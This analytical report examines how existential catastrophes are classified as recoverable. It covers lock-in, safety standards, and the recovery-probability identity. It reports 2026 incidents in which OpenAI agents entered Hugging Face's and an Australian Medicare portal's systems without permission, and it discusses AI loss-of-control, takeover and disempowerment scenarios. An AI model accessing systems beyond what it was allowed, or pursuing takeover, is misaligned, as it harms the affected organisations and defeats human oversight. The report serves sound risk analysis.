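A constitution could fix only the procedure for changing everything else. Germany's Basic Law works partly like this. Parliament can amend most of it with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, but may not abolish its protection of human dignity or its basic democratic principles. Locking in only a procedure seems recoverable as long as people can actually use it. If amendments need near-unanimous support, the constitution is almost as rigid as one that nobody can amend, but if they are too easy, a temporary majority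 can abolish the procedure and make its power permanent.

Suppose a fixed constitution has a 30% chance of containing a mistake that cuts the value of the future from 100 to 50. The future's expected value is then 85. If people could amend the constitution and would correct 80% of such mistakes, the expected value would rise to 97. But the fixed constitution would be better if there were more than about a 12% chance that somebody would use the amendment procedure to seize permanent power and destroy everything of value.

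Temporary constitutions might reduce this risk. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines that the country leading in AI invites representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution for a world with AGI. If a month is too short, they adopt one that expires after a year, and then negotiate again. His aim is "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards the best outcomes without having to decide in advance what they are. Jacob Watts, commenting on the proposal, objects that a series of ever longer constitutions could itself gradually lead to lock-in. That danger depends largely on what happens when the delegates fail to agree. If the old constitution continues by default, those who benefit from it can keep it in force by blocking agreement, whereas if it lapses, each extension needs new consent.

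A society could also refuse to lock in anything, but someone could then impose a lock-in of their own. MacAskill notes that people in power may think it reckless not to do so, in case fascists take over later. If there is a 1% chance each century that somebody succeeds, the chance is about 63% over 10,000 years and nearly 100% over 100,000. Like a dictatorship, an open society can last indefinitely only if its chance of failing each century falls towards zero.

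A society that wanted to prevent lock-in forever would probably have to make at least one rule permanent, a ban on making anything else permanent, and give somebody the means to enforce it. This would create another risk of lock-in, because an enforcer strong enough to stop every would-be dictator would also be strong enough to become a dictator.

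## Recoverability as a property of the event

People who write safety rules usually have to classify a failure long before anyone knows whether it led to extinction, collapse, disempowerment or lock-in. They can do this by assuming that some kinds of event are unrecoverable in themselves, then sorting failures by features that are visible when they happen, such as the number of deaths, the area affected and any irreparable damage. A pandemic that leaves survivors on every continent would go in a different class from one that leaves no survivors.

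The main merit of this account is that assessors can apply it without forecasting centuries of history. Two assessors who disagree about whether survivors could industrialize without coal may still agree on roughly how many people a pathogen would kill. If the disaster happens, investigators can check that estimate within a few years.

### Reversibility in existing rules

Safety rules already sort harms by features like these, and a few mention reversibility. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) has engineers place every possible accident, or "mishap", in one of four severity categories. A mishap belongs in a category if it has any one of the results listed in that category's row.

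| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
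| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Less than $100,000 |

For significant environmental harm, reversibility alone separates the top two categories. Engineers combine the category with a probability to get a risk level, so an oil spill that is unlikely but possible is a medium risk if it is reversible and a serious risk if it is not. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious risk.

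However, the standard doesn't define "reversible", so engineers have to decide for themselves whether a marsh that would take 80 years to grow back counts. Nor does the table have a place for damage that is moderate but irreversible. (These are the 2012 categories. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended version from September 2023 as the current one.)

Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes reversibility one criterion for deciding which uses of AI are high-risk. The European Commission may add a use to the Act's high-risk list if it falls in an area already covered, such as employment or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. In assessing that risk, the Commission must consider how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct it. But an outcome that harms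 health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. If an AI system violated an asylum seeker's rights by wrongly rejecting her claim, the Commission could not call the outcome easily reversible even if a judge corrected it a week later.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar criterion for choosing which dangerous capabilities to track. The possible harm must be severe, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people either feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs or can't escape it because no feasible remedy exists. A sudden harm would therefore meet the second requirement even if people could later repair it completely, while a slow one would meet it only if no feasible remedy existed.

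*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. A Russian news report, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), adds that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July and also uses a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the older framework on September 1, 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI considers whether anyone could repair the resulting damage when it chooses which capabilities to track, but not when it decides whether a model has reached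 this level.

These rules would be bad at identifying existential catastrophes, which they were not designed to do. Under the military standard, one death is enough to make a mishap catastrophic, so a single death falls in the same category as human extinction. The standard would also miss the handover from the opening example, in which people comfortably lose control of their future, because a mishap must involve death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment, and the handover might involve none of these.

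The wording about repair has a different problem, which is that whether a remedy is "available" or "feasible" depends on who is there to provide it. The same oil spill might be reversible near a port with a clean-up fleet but irreversible on a remote coast, so an assessor who studied only the spill could not tell which it was.

### The same deaths in two societies

This problem is much larger for a whole civilization. Suppose the same pathogen spreads over the same area and kills the same number of people, one in ten, in two possible worlds. The first has a year's supply of grain in storage, working hospitals and governments that trust one another. The second has just been through a war, and its people were already short of food. The recovery probability might be 95% in the first world and 50% in the second, although the event is the same in both.

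A defender of the account could add the missing information to the description of the event, so that "a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity just after a world war" counts as a different kind of event from the same pandemic in peacetime. This would fix the classification, but the added words describe the society the pandemic hits. If the assessor also has to add grain stocks, the number of surviving engineers and the state of international trade, they are mostly measuring the society's ability to recover.

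The account does better with the most extreme events. If nobody survives, grain stores and government cooperation no longer matter. Apart from unusual cases involving worthy successors or machines that recreate humans, an assessor can call extinction unrecoverable without knowing anything about the society it destroyed. But people need a severity scale mainly for intermediate disasters, where the condition of the survivors matters most.

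### Losses outside the event

Greaves considers an "intrinsicality requirement", under which only what is part of an event can make it a catastrophe. This requirement would support judging an event by what happens during it. The Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 counts as a catastrophe because we naturally include the deaths it caused when we talk about the tsunami. The earlier example of helping somebody across the road would not count, because the dictatorship that followed is not part of the help.

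The requirement is fairly plausible for ordinary disasters, although Greaves has doubts even there. COVID-19 disrupted education, economies and cultural life for years, and it seems reasonable to count those effects when judging how bad the pandemic was.

The requirement fails for existential catastrophes because most of the loss is spread over the future. If everyone alive died tomorrow, the eight billion deaths would be less than a millionth of all the lives lost, based on Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ possible future lives. Extinction, permanent collapse and a lasting dictatorship all count as existential catastrophes mainly because of what happens, or fails to happen, long afterwards. Greaves rejects the requirement because it would exclude the cases that the concept of existential catastrophe is meant to cover.

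A defender of the account can accept this and still sort events by their visible features, treating deaths and ruined cities as signs of a much larger loss to come, just as a high fever can indicate a dangerous infection. This version is more reasonable, but it works only if the signs are reliable.

### The secret lock-in

In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has already made the regime permanent, and only the regime's inner circle knows this. If the resistance later found out, the news would be terrible, but Greaves thinks the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and that people would only be learning about it later.

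Some invented numbers show how a definition can give that verdict. Suppose that the future is worth 100 if the regime falls and 1 if it is permanent. Before the discovery, the evidence gives a 20% chance that it is permanent, so the expected value of the future is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 100 = 80.2

Now suppose that the resistance finds documents that raise the chance to 95%. The expected value falls to

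0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95

On a simple comparison of the two figures, about 93% of the expected value has disappeared, so finding the documents would count as an existential catastrophe even with a 90% cutoff.

To work out what the discovery *causes*, one has to hold fixed everything it can't influence. Finding documents doesn't install the technology that protects the regime. If the regime was already permanent, it would be permanent whether or not anyone found them. If it was fragile, it would still be fragile, and the documents would have to be misleading, perhaps because the dictators had forged them. The chance of permanence used in the calculation therefore stays at 20%, and the expected value stays at 80.2. The discovery has caused no loss at all. (It would cause one if the resistance despaired and stopped fighting a regime it could have beaten.)

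Greaves calls the first method conditioning and the second counterfactual imaging. She prefers the second but thinks the choice matters little in practice. Even if the discovery counted as a catastrophe, nobody would have reason to spend money preventing it, because avoiding bad news about the regime would also mean giving up the chance of good news.

On the day of the takeover, a permanent regime and a fragile one could have the same soldiers in the streets and the same number of prisoners. An assessor who relied on visible features would have to put both takeovers in the same class, although one was far worse. People would notice a dramatic change only when they found the documents, after the loss had happened.

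### Catastrophes with no single event

Some catastrophes may involve no takeover to classify. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". She calls the corresponding view of AI risk the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

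The disruptions Kasirzadeh has in mind include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. Researchers usually call these social risks and treat them separately from existential ones because each seems limited in scope and recoverable. In effect, they classify the risks by the features of each event. Kasirzadeh objects that this neglects how the harms might build on one another. As elections, markets and public trust weaken, a failure in one can spread to the others, which then make the original failure worse.

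*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a related idea, in which AI causes several different harms, these harms make one another much worse, and together they cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Some of these harms are systemic, meaning they result from many people's actions rather than from a single acute event.

The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Inequality can cause unrest, which leaves governments less able to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. Wealthy people hold much of the power needed to stop the damage, but they may be protected from it and so have less reason to act. Each crisis also uses up resources needed for the next, as when COVID-19 left Britain's health system with little spare capacity.

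Suppose a government has 100 emergency teams and faces four crises, each of which needs 30 teams for a year. It could handle any three at once, but all four together would need 120 teams, so some of the work would go undone. An assessor who classified the crises one at a time would call each of them manageable. The military standard does allow a mishap to be a series of events, but an assessor would have to know in advance which events belonged together.

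Bales describes three ways in which a polycrisis could become existential. Power could become concentrated in very few hands, people could gradually hand control to AI systems, or a weakened society could fail to stop a takeover that a healthy one would have prevented. He claims only that these paths are plausible enough to deserve study, not that they are likely. He chooses to focus on harms that make one another worse, but acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Someone who considers these paths very improbable could reasonably keep classifying most disasters one at a time, but would need an argument about how societies respond to repeated damage, which can't be drawn from the features of the separate disasters.

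### Crossing a threshold

Kasirzadeh's scenario does end with an event, the trigger that starts the final collapse, but the trigger may be quite small. Bales mentions the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, a serious but recoverable loss. A similar attack on a society close to collapse might start the final breakdown, and the attack's own features would give little warning of this. If people gradually hand control to AI systems, there may be no trigger at all.

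A better reply is that the event is the crossing of a threshold, the moment when recovery stops being realistic. In the earlier example of a disempowerment spiral, the city crossed one between its fourth and fifth years, when the gang became too large for the honest police to break up. Greaves notes that we would not naturally call every fact about history an event. If humanity never settled another planet, for instance, that would be a non-event, but something that made settlement much less likely could still be an existential catastrophe. Crossing a threshold could count in the same way, because it makes recovery much less likely.

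This preserves the idea that every catastrophe has an event, but loses most of the account's practical merit. On the day a society crosses a threshold, the shops may be open, the same government may be in office, and there may be no additional deaths. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the thresholds open, and suggests that setting them would require risk assessment, historical evidence, a range of experts and regular revision. An assessor would therefore have to do more than record what happened.

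An existential catastrophe may not happen on a particular day. Greaves discusses a definition under which one has occurred between two dates if the future's expected value has fallen by a large enough fraction between them. The expected value is calculated from objective chances, which don't depend on what anybody knows. President Kennedy seems to have had something like this in mind when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". A regime's chance of lasting forever could be close to 100% in this sense, even if everyone outside its inner circle expected it to fall. Greaves slightly prefers probabilities based on evidence, because different sciences describe the world at different levels and it isn't clear which should supply the chances.

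The definition would cover a gradual decline, but whether the decline counted as an existential catastrophe would depend on which dates one compared. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the future loses 5% of its remaining expected value every year. No single year comes close to being an existential catastrophe. Measured from the start, the loss passes a 50% cutoff after 14 years and a 90% cutoff after 45. A government that reviewed its risks every ten years would find a loss of about 40% since the previous review, below both cutoffs. It could complete four reviews without recording an existential catastrophe, although by the fourth the future would have lost about 87% of its original expected value.

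## Recoverability as a property of a civilization's later capacities

The same pathogen can leave one society able to recover and another unable to, so an assessor might look at the survivors instead of the event. On this account, a catastrophe is unrecoverable if the survivors lack the means to restore what they lost.

Under this account, an assessor must predict what people could still do after a disaster had damaged their institutions, supplies and communications. A country's present wealth predicts this poorly, especially if automation has left few people with the skills to run farms and factories themselves.

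### What survivors need to be able to do

Suppose all the ports and warehouses on a continent run on the same AI system, which starts sending grain to the wrong places. To recover, people would need five capacities, all of which Sienicki and Sienicki discuss in some form:

- Detecting the failure. Officials must notice that the software is causing the shortages, which might at first look like the result of a bad harvest.
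- Stopping its cause. They must find every copy of the system that is still giving orders, and shut it down without halting the deliveries that do arrive.
- Coordinating. Regions with full warehouses must agree to feed regions with empty ones, and somebody must have the authority to send the trucks.
- Rebuilding. Engineers must replace the system, or clerks must learn to run the ports with telephones and paper.
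- Correcting institutions. Legislators must change the rules that let one system run every port, or the same thing may happen again.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society may keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to get them to where people need them. An inventory of trucks, grain and engineers would miss much of this loss. They also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If other companies' software has already acted on the faulty orders, switching off the original system prevents new mistakes but doesn't bring back the grain.

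The capacities don't have to come into use in this order. For example, an automatic limit on how much grain can leave a region might contain a failure before anyone understood it. Their importance also depends on the disaster. Survivors of a nuclear war would mainly need to rebuild, whereas people who had gradually lost control to AI systems might have intact cities and need only to notice the loss and reverse it. To do that, they would need to have already preserved practical skills, a right to contest decisions, and infrastructure that could run without the AI systems in charge.

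The account has trouble with slow recoveries. A century after the pandemic, the farming towns can't make steel or generate electricity, so an assessor who listed their capacities would find almost none of the means to rebuild an industrial civilization. But if they keep their schools open, their descendants might acquire those means over the next 500 years. "The means to restore what they lost" therefore has to include the ability to acquire means they don't yet have. Otherwise the account would class every slow recovery as a permanent loss. But with this addition, an assessor again has to forecast centuries of history.

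Another difficulty is that people may have a capacity and never use it. The immortal dictator considered earlier could free his subjects on any day, but that doesn't make their situation recoverable if the account covers only what the subjects themselves can do. A contented population that could dismiss its AI rulers but never does is a harder case. These people still have the means, so their situation is recoverable on this account, which fits the view that people who can dismiss a ruler have only delegated power. But someone who cares about how the future actually turns out may think an unused power matters very little.

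### The accounting identity

These capacities enter a calculation of risk through Q, the recovery probability. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and let E be the event that at least one unrecoverable outcome happens. Every future that includes E either includes C or doesn't, so

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C)

The probability that both E and C happen is the probability of C multiplied by the probability of E given C. If p is the probability of C, and Q is the probability of avoiding E once C has happened, this is p(1 − Q). Writing r for the last term gives the formula from the beginning of the report:

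P(E) = p(1 − Q) + r

This identity follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it is true whatever the connection between catastrophes and recovery, and it provides no evidence about how large the risk is. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of p, Q or r in their conceptual preprint from October 2026. They offer the identity to keep different claims apart.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, Q is 95%, and there is a 1% chance of an unrecoverable outcome without a catastrophe. The total existential risk is

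0.10 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.015, or 1.5%

If better preparation raises Q to 99%, the total becomes

0.10 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.011, or 1.1%

The preparation reduces the total risk by only about 27%, although it reduces the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe, p(1 − Q), by 80%, from 0.5% to 0.1%. An official who considered only catastrophes would mistake the 80% for the reduction in total risk. Even guaranteed recovery from every catastrophe would leave the 1% risk of reaching an unrecoverable outcome by another route, such as the gradual handover.

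Halving the chance of a catastrophe instead, with Q still at 95%, would reduce the total to 1.25%, so on these figures better recovery reduces existential risk more. But better recovery leaves a 10% chance of a disaster that might kill hundreds of millions of people, and an official who also cares about those deaths could reasonably choose prevention.

Q is also harder to estimate than it looks from the formula, because it is the chance of avoiding every unrecoverable outcome at once. Suppose that after a catastrophe there is a 99% chance of avoiding extinction, a 97% chance of avoiding permanent collapse and a 98% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Multiplying the three gives about 94%, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that this assumes the outcomes are independent. If no two of them can happen together, the chances of failure add up to 6% and Q is 94%. If extinction and disempowerment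 occur only in futures that also involve collapse, Q is 97%. MacAskill's optimistic estimate of recovery after a collapse covers only part of Q, since people might regain today's technology without regaining control of their future.

The term p(1 − Q) covers every future in which a catastrophe and an unrecoverable outcome both happen, even if the first did not cause the second. A dictator might make his rule permanent ten years after an unrelated pandemic. Better hospitals would have saved lives in the pandemic without stopping him. An analyst who claims that improved recovery would reduce this part of the risk has to explain how the catastrophe contributes to the permanent loss.

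### How Q can mislead

Suppose that the 10% chance of a catastrophe consists of a 9.5% chance of one that people recover from and a 0.5% chance of one that they don't. A government introduces controls on AI that cut the first figure to 4.75% and the second to 0.4%. Both kinds of catastrophe have become less likely, but Q, the chance that people would recover if a catastrophe happened, has fallen from 95% to about 92%.

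| | Recoverable catastrophe | Unrecoverable catastrophe | Any catastrophe | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 9.5% | 0.5% | 10% | 95% |
| With the controls | 4.75% | 0.4% | 5.15% | 92.2% |
| Twice as many recoverable catastrophes | 19% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 97.4% |

Q falls when a policy mainly prevents the milder catastrophes, even though survivors of any particular disaster would be just as capable as before. Similarly, when a hospital sends patients with minor injuries to local clinics, a larger proportion of its remaining patients die, although its doctors are no worse.

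The bottom row shows the opposite mistake. If a government did nothing about the worst catastrophes and allowed twice as many of the others, Q would rise to 97.4%, so judging the policy by Q would wrongly count it as a success.

Q also depends on how bad a disaster must be to count as a catastrophe. If an assessor lowers the threshold to include a further 10% chance of smaller disasters, all certain to end in recovery, p rises from 10% to 20% and Q rises from 95% to 97.5%. The product p(1 − Q) stays at 0.5% because only the definition has changed. Two assessors may therefore publish different values of Q solely because they define a catastrophe differently.

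Sienicki and Sienicki recommend judging a policy by its effect on the whole sum instead of on Q alone. To see whether survivors have become more capable, an assessor can also hold the disaster fixed, for example a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, and compare the likelihood of recovery before and after the policy.

### When safeguards and recovery fail together

Q is the chance of recovery given that a catastrophe has happened, which means the safeguards against it have failed. Whatever defeated the safeguards may also have damaged the means of recovery. For example, a center that monitors AI systems for dangerous behavior may use the same communications network as the emergency services. If the network goes down, the center misses the warning and the emergency services can't organize a response.

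For example, suppose the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing, and emergency exercises suggest that recovery would fail 5% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance that both fail. But the exercises took place with the network running. Suppose that the 10% includes a 2% chance that the safeguards fail because the network is down, and that recovery without the network fails half the time. The chance that both fail is then

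0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.014, or 1.4%

This is nearly three times the first estimate. The identity still holds because Q is conditional on the safeguards having failed, so in this example it is 86%, not 95%.

Sienicki and Sienicki advise against counting safeguards, because ten checks that rely on the same data center may all fail at once. Similarly, a hospital's backup generator doesn't help if its fuel comes from a depot that has also lost power.

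Completely separating prevention from recovery would be expensive, and sometimes harmful, because the engineers who prevent failures are often the best people to repair them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, includes among its recommendations stronger safety cultures and secure design, which do at least as much to prevent an emergency as to end one. Sharing staff and equipment becomes dangerous when one failure can disable both prevention and recovery.

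Stopping a disaster may also use up the means of recovering from it. In another paper for RAND, Vermeer examined technical responses that the United States could carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach, after a catastrophic loss of control. He found that every option had significant limitations and risks, and he treats the paper only as a first step towards understanding them. The paper doesn't cover local or nontechnical responses, which might do less damage. But if a government could stop a system only by shutting down infrastructure that people needed for food and medicine, stopping it would make rebuilding harder.

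### Does credit for resilience invite more risk?

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which discusses how to respond when AI systems escape human control, argues that weak resilience makes recovery slower, costlier and less likely to succeed. The paper recommends more secure supplies of food and medicine, and spare capacity in the power system. Leaders are more likely to order an emergency shutdown in time if they know that people can live through it.

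Resilience helps people recover from a catastrophe, and it may also let them stop a failure before it becomes one. A president who expects a shutdown to cut power for a week and kill a million people will probably hesitate, perhaps until the shutdown no longer works. If hospitals have a month of fuel and towns have a month of food, she can act on weaker evidence.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* also suggests that resilience would deter AI systems from attempting a takeover by making them less sure of success. This is more speculative, because it assumes that a system can judge how resilient people are and would rather do nothing than risk failure. A patient system might instead wait longer or plan to destroy the food stores first.

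However, resilience could encourage people to take more risks, just as a new flood wall may encourage a town to build houses next to the river. Suppose a regulator limits only p(1 − Q), the risk of an unrecoverable outcome through a catastrophe, to 0.5%. When Q is 95%, developers could create up to a 10% chance of catastrophe. If Q rises to 99%, they could create up to a 50% chance and still meet the limit. The existential risk would be no higher, but people would be five times as likely to suffer or die in a catastrophe.

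The higher p is, the more an error in Q matters. If Q is two percentage points lower than the regulator believes, the risk is 0.2 percentage points higher than the regulator believes when p is 10%, and one point higher when p is 50%. Nobody can test Q empirically without a catastrophe, so a developer could use a doubtful estimate of recovery to justify a real increase in danger.

A rule based on p(1 − Q) also lets AI companies use taxpayer-funded grain stores and spare transformers to justify larger risks. This could weaken support for resilience, since a town might reasonably object to storing food so that a company can cut back on testing.

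Making society more resilient is still worthwhile, because a higher Q reduces existential risk if p stays the same, and may save lives in other disasters too. A separate limit on p, like the one suggested earlier for recoverable disasters, would keep that benefit without permitting more catastrophes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* presents resilience as easier to achieve politically than a slowdown in AI development. That makes resilience attractive, but it also makes politicians more likely to choose it instead of limits on p.

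### Detection and response in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give small-scale evidence about detection, response and institutional correction. In both, AI agents from OpenAI entered another organization's computers without permission.

The first incident to become public was an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It began on July 11. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack the same day, unaware that its own agents had carried it out. OpenAI began investigating a breach of its own systems on July 19 and realized on July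 20 that the two incidents were the same.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account, on July 21, that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI began the investigation that linked the activity to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports even earlier signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI's technical report and an outside review appeared on August 26, more than six weeks after the intrusion began.

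Hugging Face's own understanding also changed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces the company's account from the first notice on July 16 to a detailed reconstruction on July 27 and a correction on July 30 about which outside parties had been involved.

The nine days it took to identify the source matter because governments may need to know who is behind an attack before they can respond together. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* reports that attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. Hugging Face contained its attack without knowing the source, so attribution isn't always necessary. It would matter more if the attacker could keep trying from somewhere else.

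The other incident involved a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Dates are in Australian time.

| Step | Date | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent enters the portal | June 19 | 0 |
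| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | September 10 | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | September 11 | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | September 15 | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | About September 19 | 92 |

Most of the delay came before the Australian government knew about the access. Its own systems had not detected it either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

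Later responses were faster. In October, an OpenAI executive told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitored its models in real time during tests, which had let it tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his testimony and says the government hoped to pass new safety laws in early 2027. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed period, though HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that the length of that period was still unclear. The decision came almost five months after the original access, and the laws had not yet been passed.

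The delays are a reason not to assume that people will notice an AI failure at once. A harmful process that doubled every ten days would grow to about 42 times its original size in the 54 days that passed before OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident. Neither incident grew this way, but a plan that depended on stopping such a process within a week would need better evidence that somebody would detect it in time.

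The two cases show very little about whether a civilization could recover from a catastrophe. Nobody had to restore a food supply, find new leaders or teach a lost skill. The people who responded had electricity, telephones and available colleagues, and courts and parliaments were working normally. Two cases are also too few to estimate how often such incidents are detected, and any estimate would leave out the incidents that nobody noticed.

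Sienicki and Sienicki argue that recovery rates from local incidents and simulations don't directly estimate Q. They suggest measuring narrower quantities, such as the chance of detecting a specified dangerous behavior while people can still stop it, and the chance of stopping it once detected. Even good measurements would come from societies with working institutions. To apply them to a world after a catastrophe, an analyst would have to say which of those institutions would survive, and why.

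## Recoverability as a matter of lost options

A civilization can regain all its capacities and still lose most of its future options. Suppose that, to end a war over AI, governments give one AI system permanent authority over everything beyond the Earth. Fifty years later, people have rebuilt their cities, laboratories and parliaments, and can do everything they could do before the war. However, humanity has lost the freedom to settle other stars without the system's permission. An assessor who looked only at capacities would miss that loss and conclude that humanity had recovered.

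On the options account, a catastrophe is unrecoverable to the extent that it removes worthwhile futures that people could otherwise have chosen. The farming towns in the earlier example have lost nearly all industrial capacity, but if they are likely to rebuild within a thousand years, they keep most of the good futures that were open before the pandemic.

### Irreversible choices in economics

This idea comes from the economics of conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Preserving the forest leaves open the option of logging it later, but clearing it permanently removes the option of keeping it. A government that doesn't yet know what the forest is worth should count that lost option as one of the costs of logging.

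The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), the result is that a rational person who expects to learn more before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. Subjects' choices in that paper's experiment strongly supported this.

A two-period example with invented numbers shows where the value of an option comes from. A government is deciding whether to deploy an AI system, and deployment can't be undone. There is a 70% chance that the system is good, which would be worth 100, and a 30% chance that it is bad, which would be worth −100. The government can deploy it now, or first spend one period on research that will show whether it is good or bad. Waiting means a loss of 10.

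| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 | 40 |
| Wait, then deploy whatever the research shows | 40 − 10 | 30 |
| Wait, then deploy only if the system is good | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 10 | 60 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |

A government that waits gets 60 if it uses the research and 30 if it ignores it, so the option to learn is worth 30. This equals the expected loss that the research prevents, a 30% chance of losing 100. Waiting itself loses 10, so the government ends up 20 better off than if it had deployed at once.

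Economists have names for both figures, though usage varies. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes "quasi-option value", a concept from environmental economics, from the "option value" used in analysing business investments. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites later work by Traeger that defines the two terms. Quasi-option value is the value of learning once one has decided to wait (30 here), and option value is the net gain from waiting (20). However, the chapter's own formula for quasi-option value would give 20.

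The value of waiting depends on how much the government can learn. If the research were right only 80% of the time, the government would sometimes reject a good system and sometimes deploy a bad one. Waiting would then be worth 40, no better than deploying at once. If the government learned nothing from the research, waiting would waste 10.

The case for waiting also depends on the deployment being irrevocable. If the government could switch off a bad system after one period and lose only 10, deploying now would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 = 67. That is better than waiting, because the government would learn from using the system and could act on what it learned. Many real choices are partly reversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects of an action would fade by themselves and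 how far people could undo them.

There is little evidence on how large such values are in practice, and the two studies cited here are not about catastrophes. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year before committing accounted for more than three-quarters of what they would pay.

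### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable things

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) argues that people mean different things when they call a loss irreversible. He points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never have the afternoon back. A loss can also be permanent without being important, like the loss of a wisdom tooth.

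People concerned about irreversible harm are sometimes worried about lost option value. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so cutting emissions early makes it easier to limit warming later if it turns out to be severe. Sunstein calls the extra amount worth paying for this flexibility an "irreversibility premium".

At other times they mean that something irreplaceable will disappear. If tigers died out, people would lose the option of seeing a tiger or studying its genes, but they would also lose something distinct in kind, for which neither money nor another animal is a substitute. Sunstein doesn't think this makes tigers infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to save a species. Recognizing that the loss is distinct also doesn't determine how much a government should spend to prevent it.

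The phrase "even in another form" in the definition of an unrecoverable loss leaves open what counts as another form. Someone concerned only with options will accept any equally good future, but someone who values a particular river for its history may not accept an artificial replacement, however closely it resembles the original.

### Three readings of humanity's potential

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential, which sounds like a loss of options. Greaves considers three readings of "potential": the value of the best future still possible, the expected value of the future, and the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course open to it. Ord mentions both the best possible future and the best course of action in a note to *The Precipice*.

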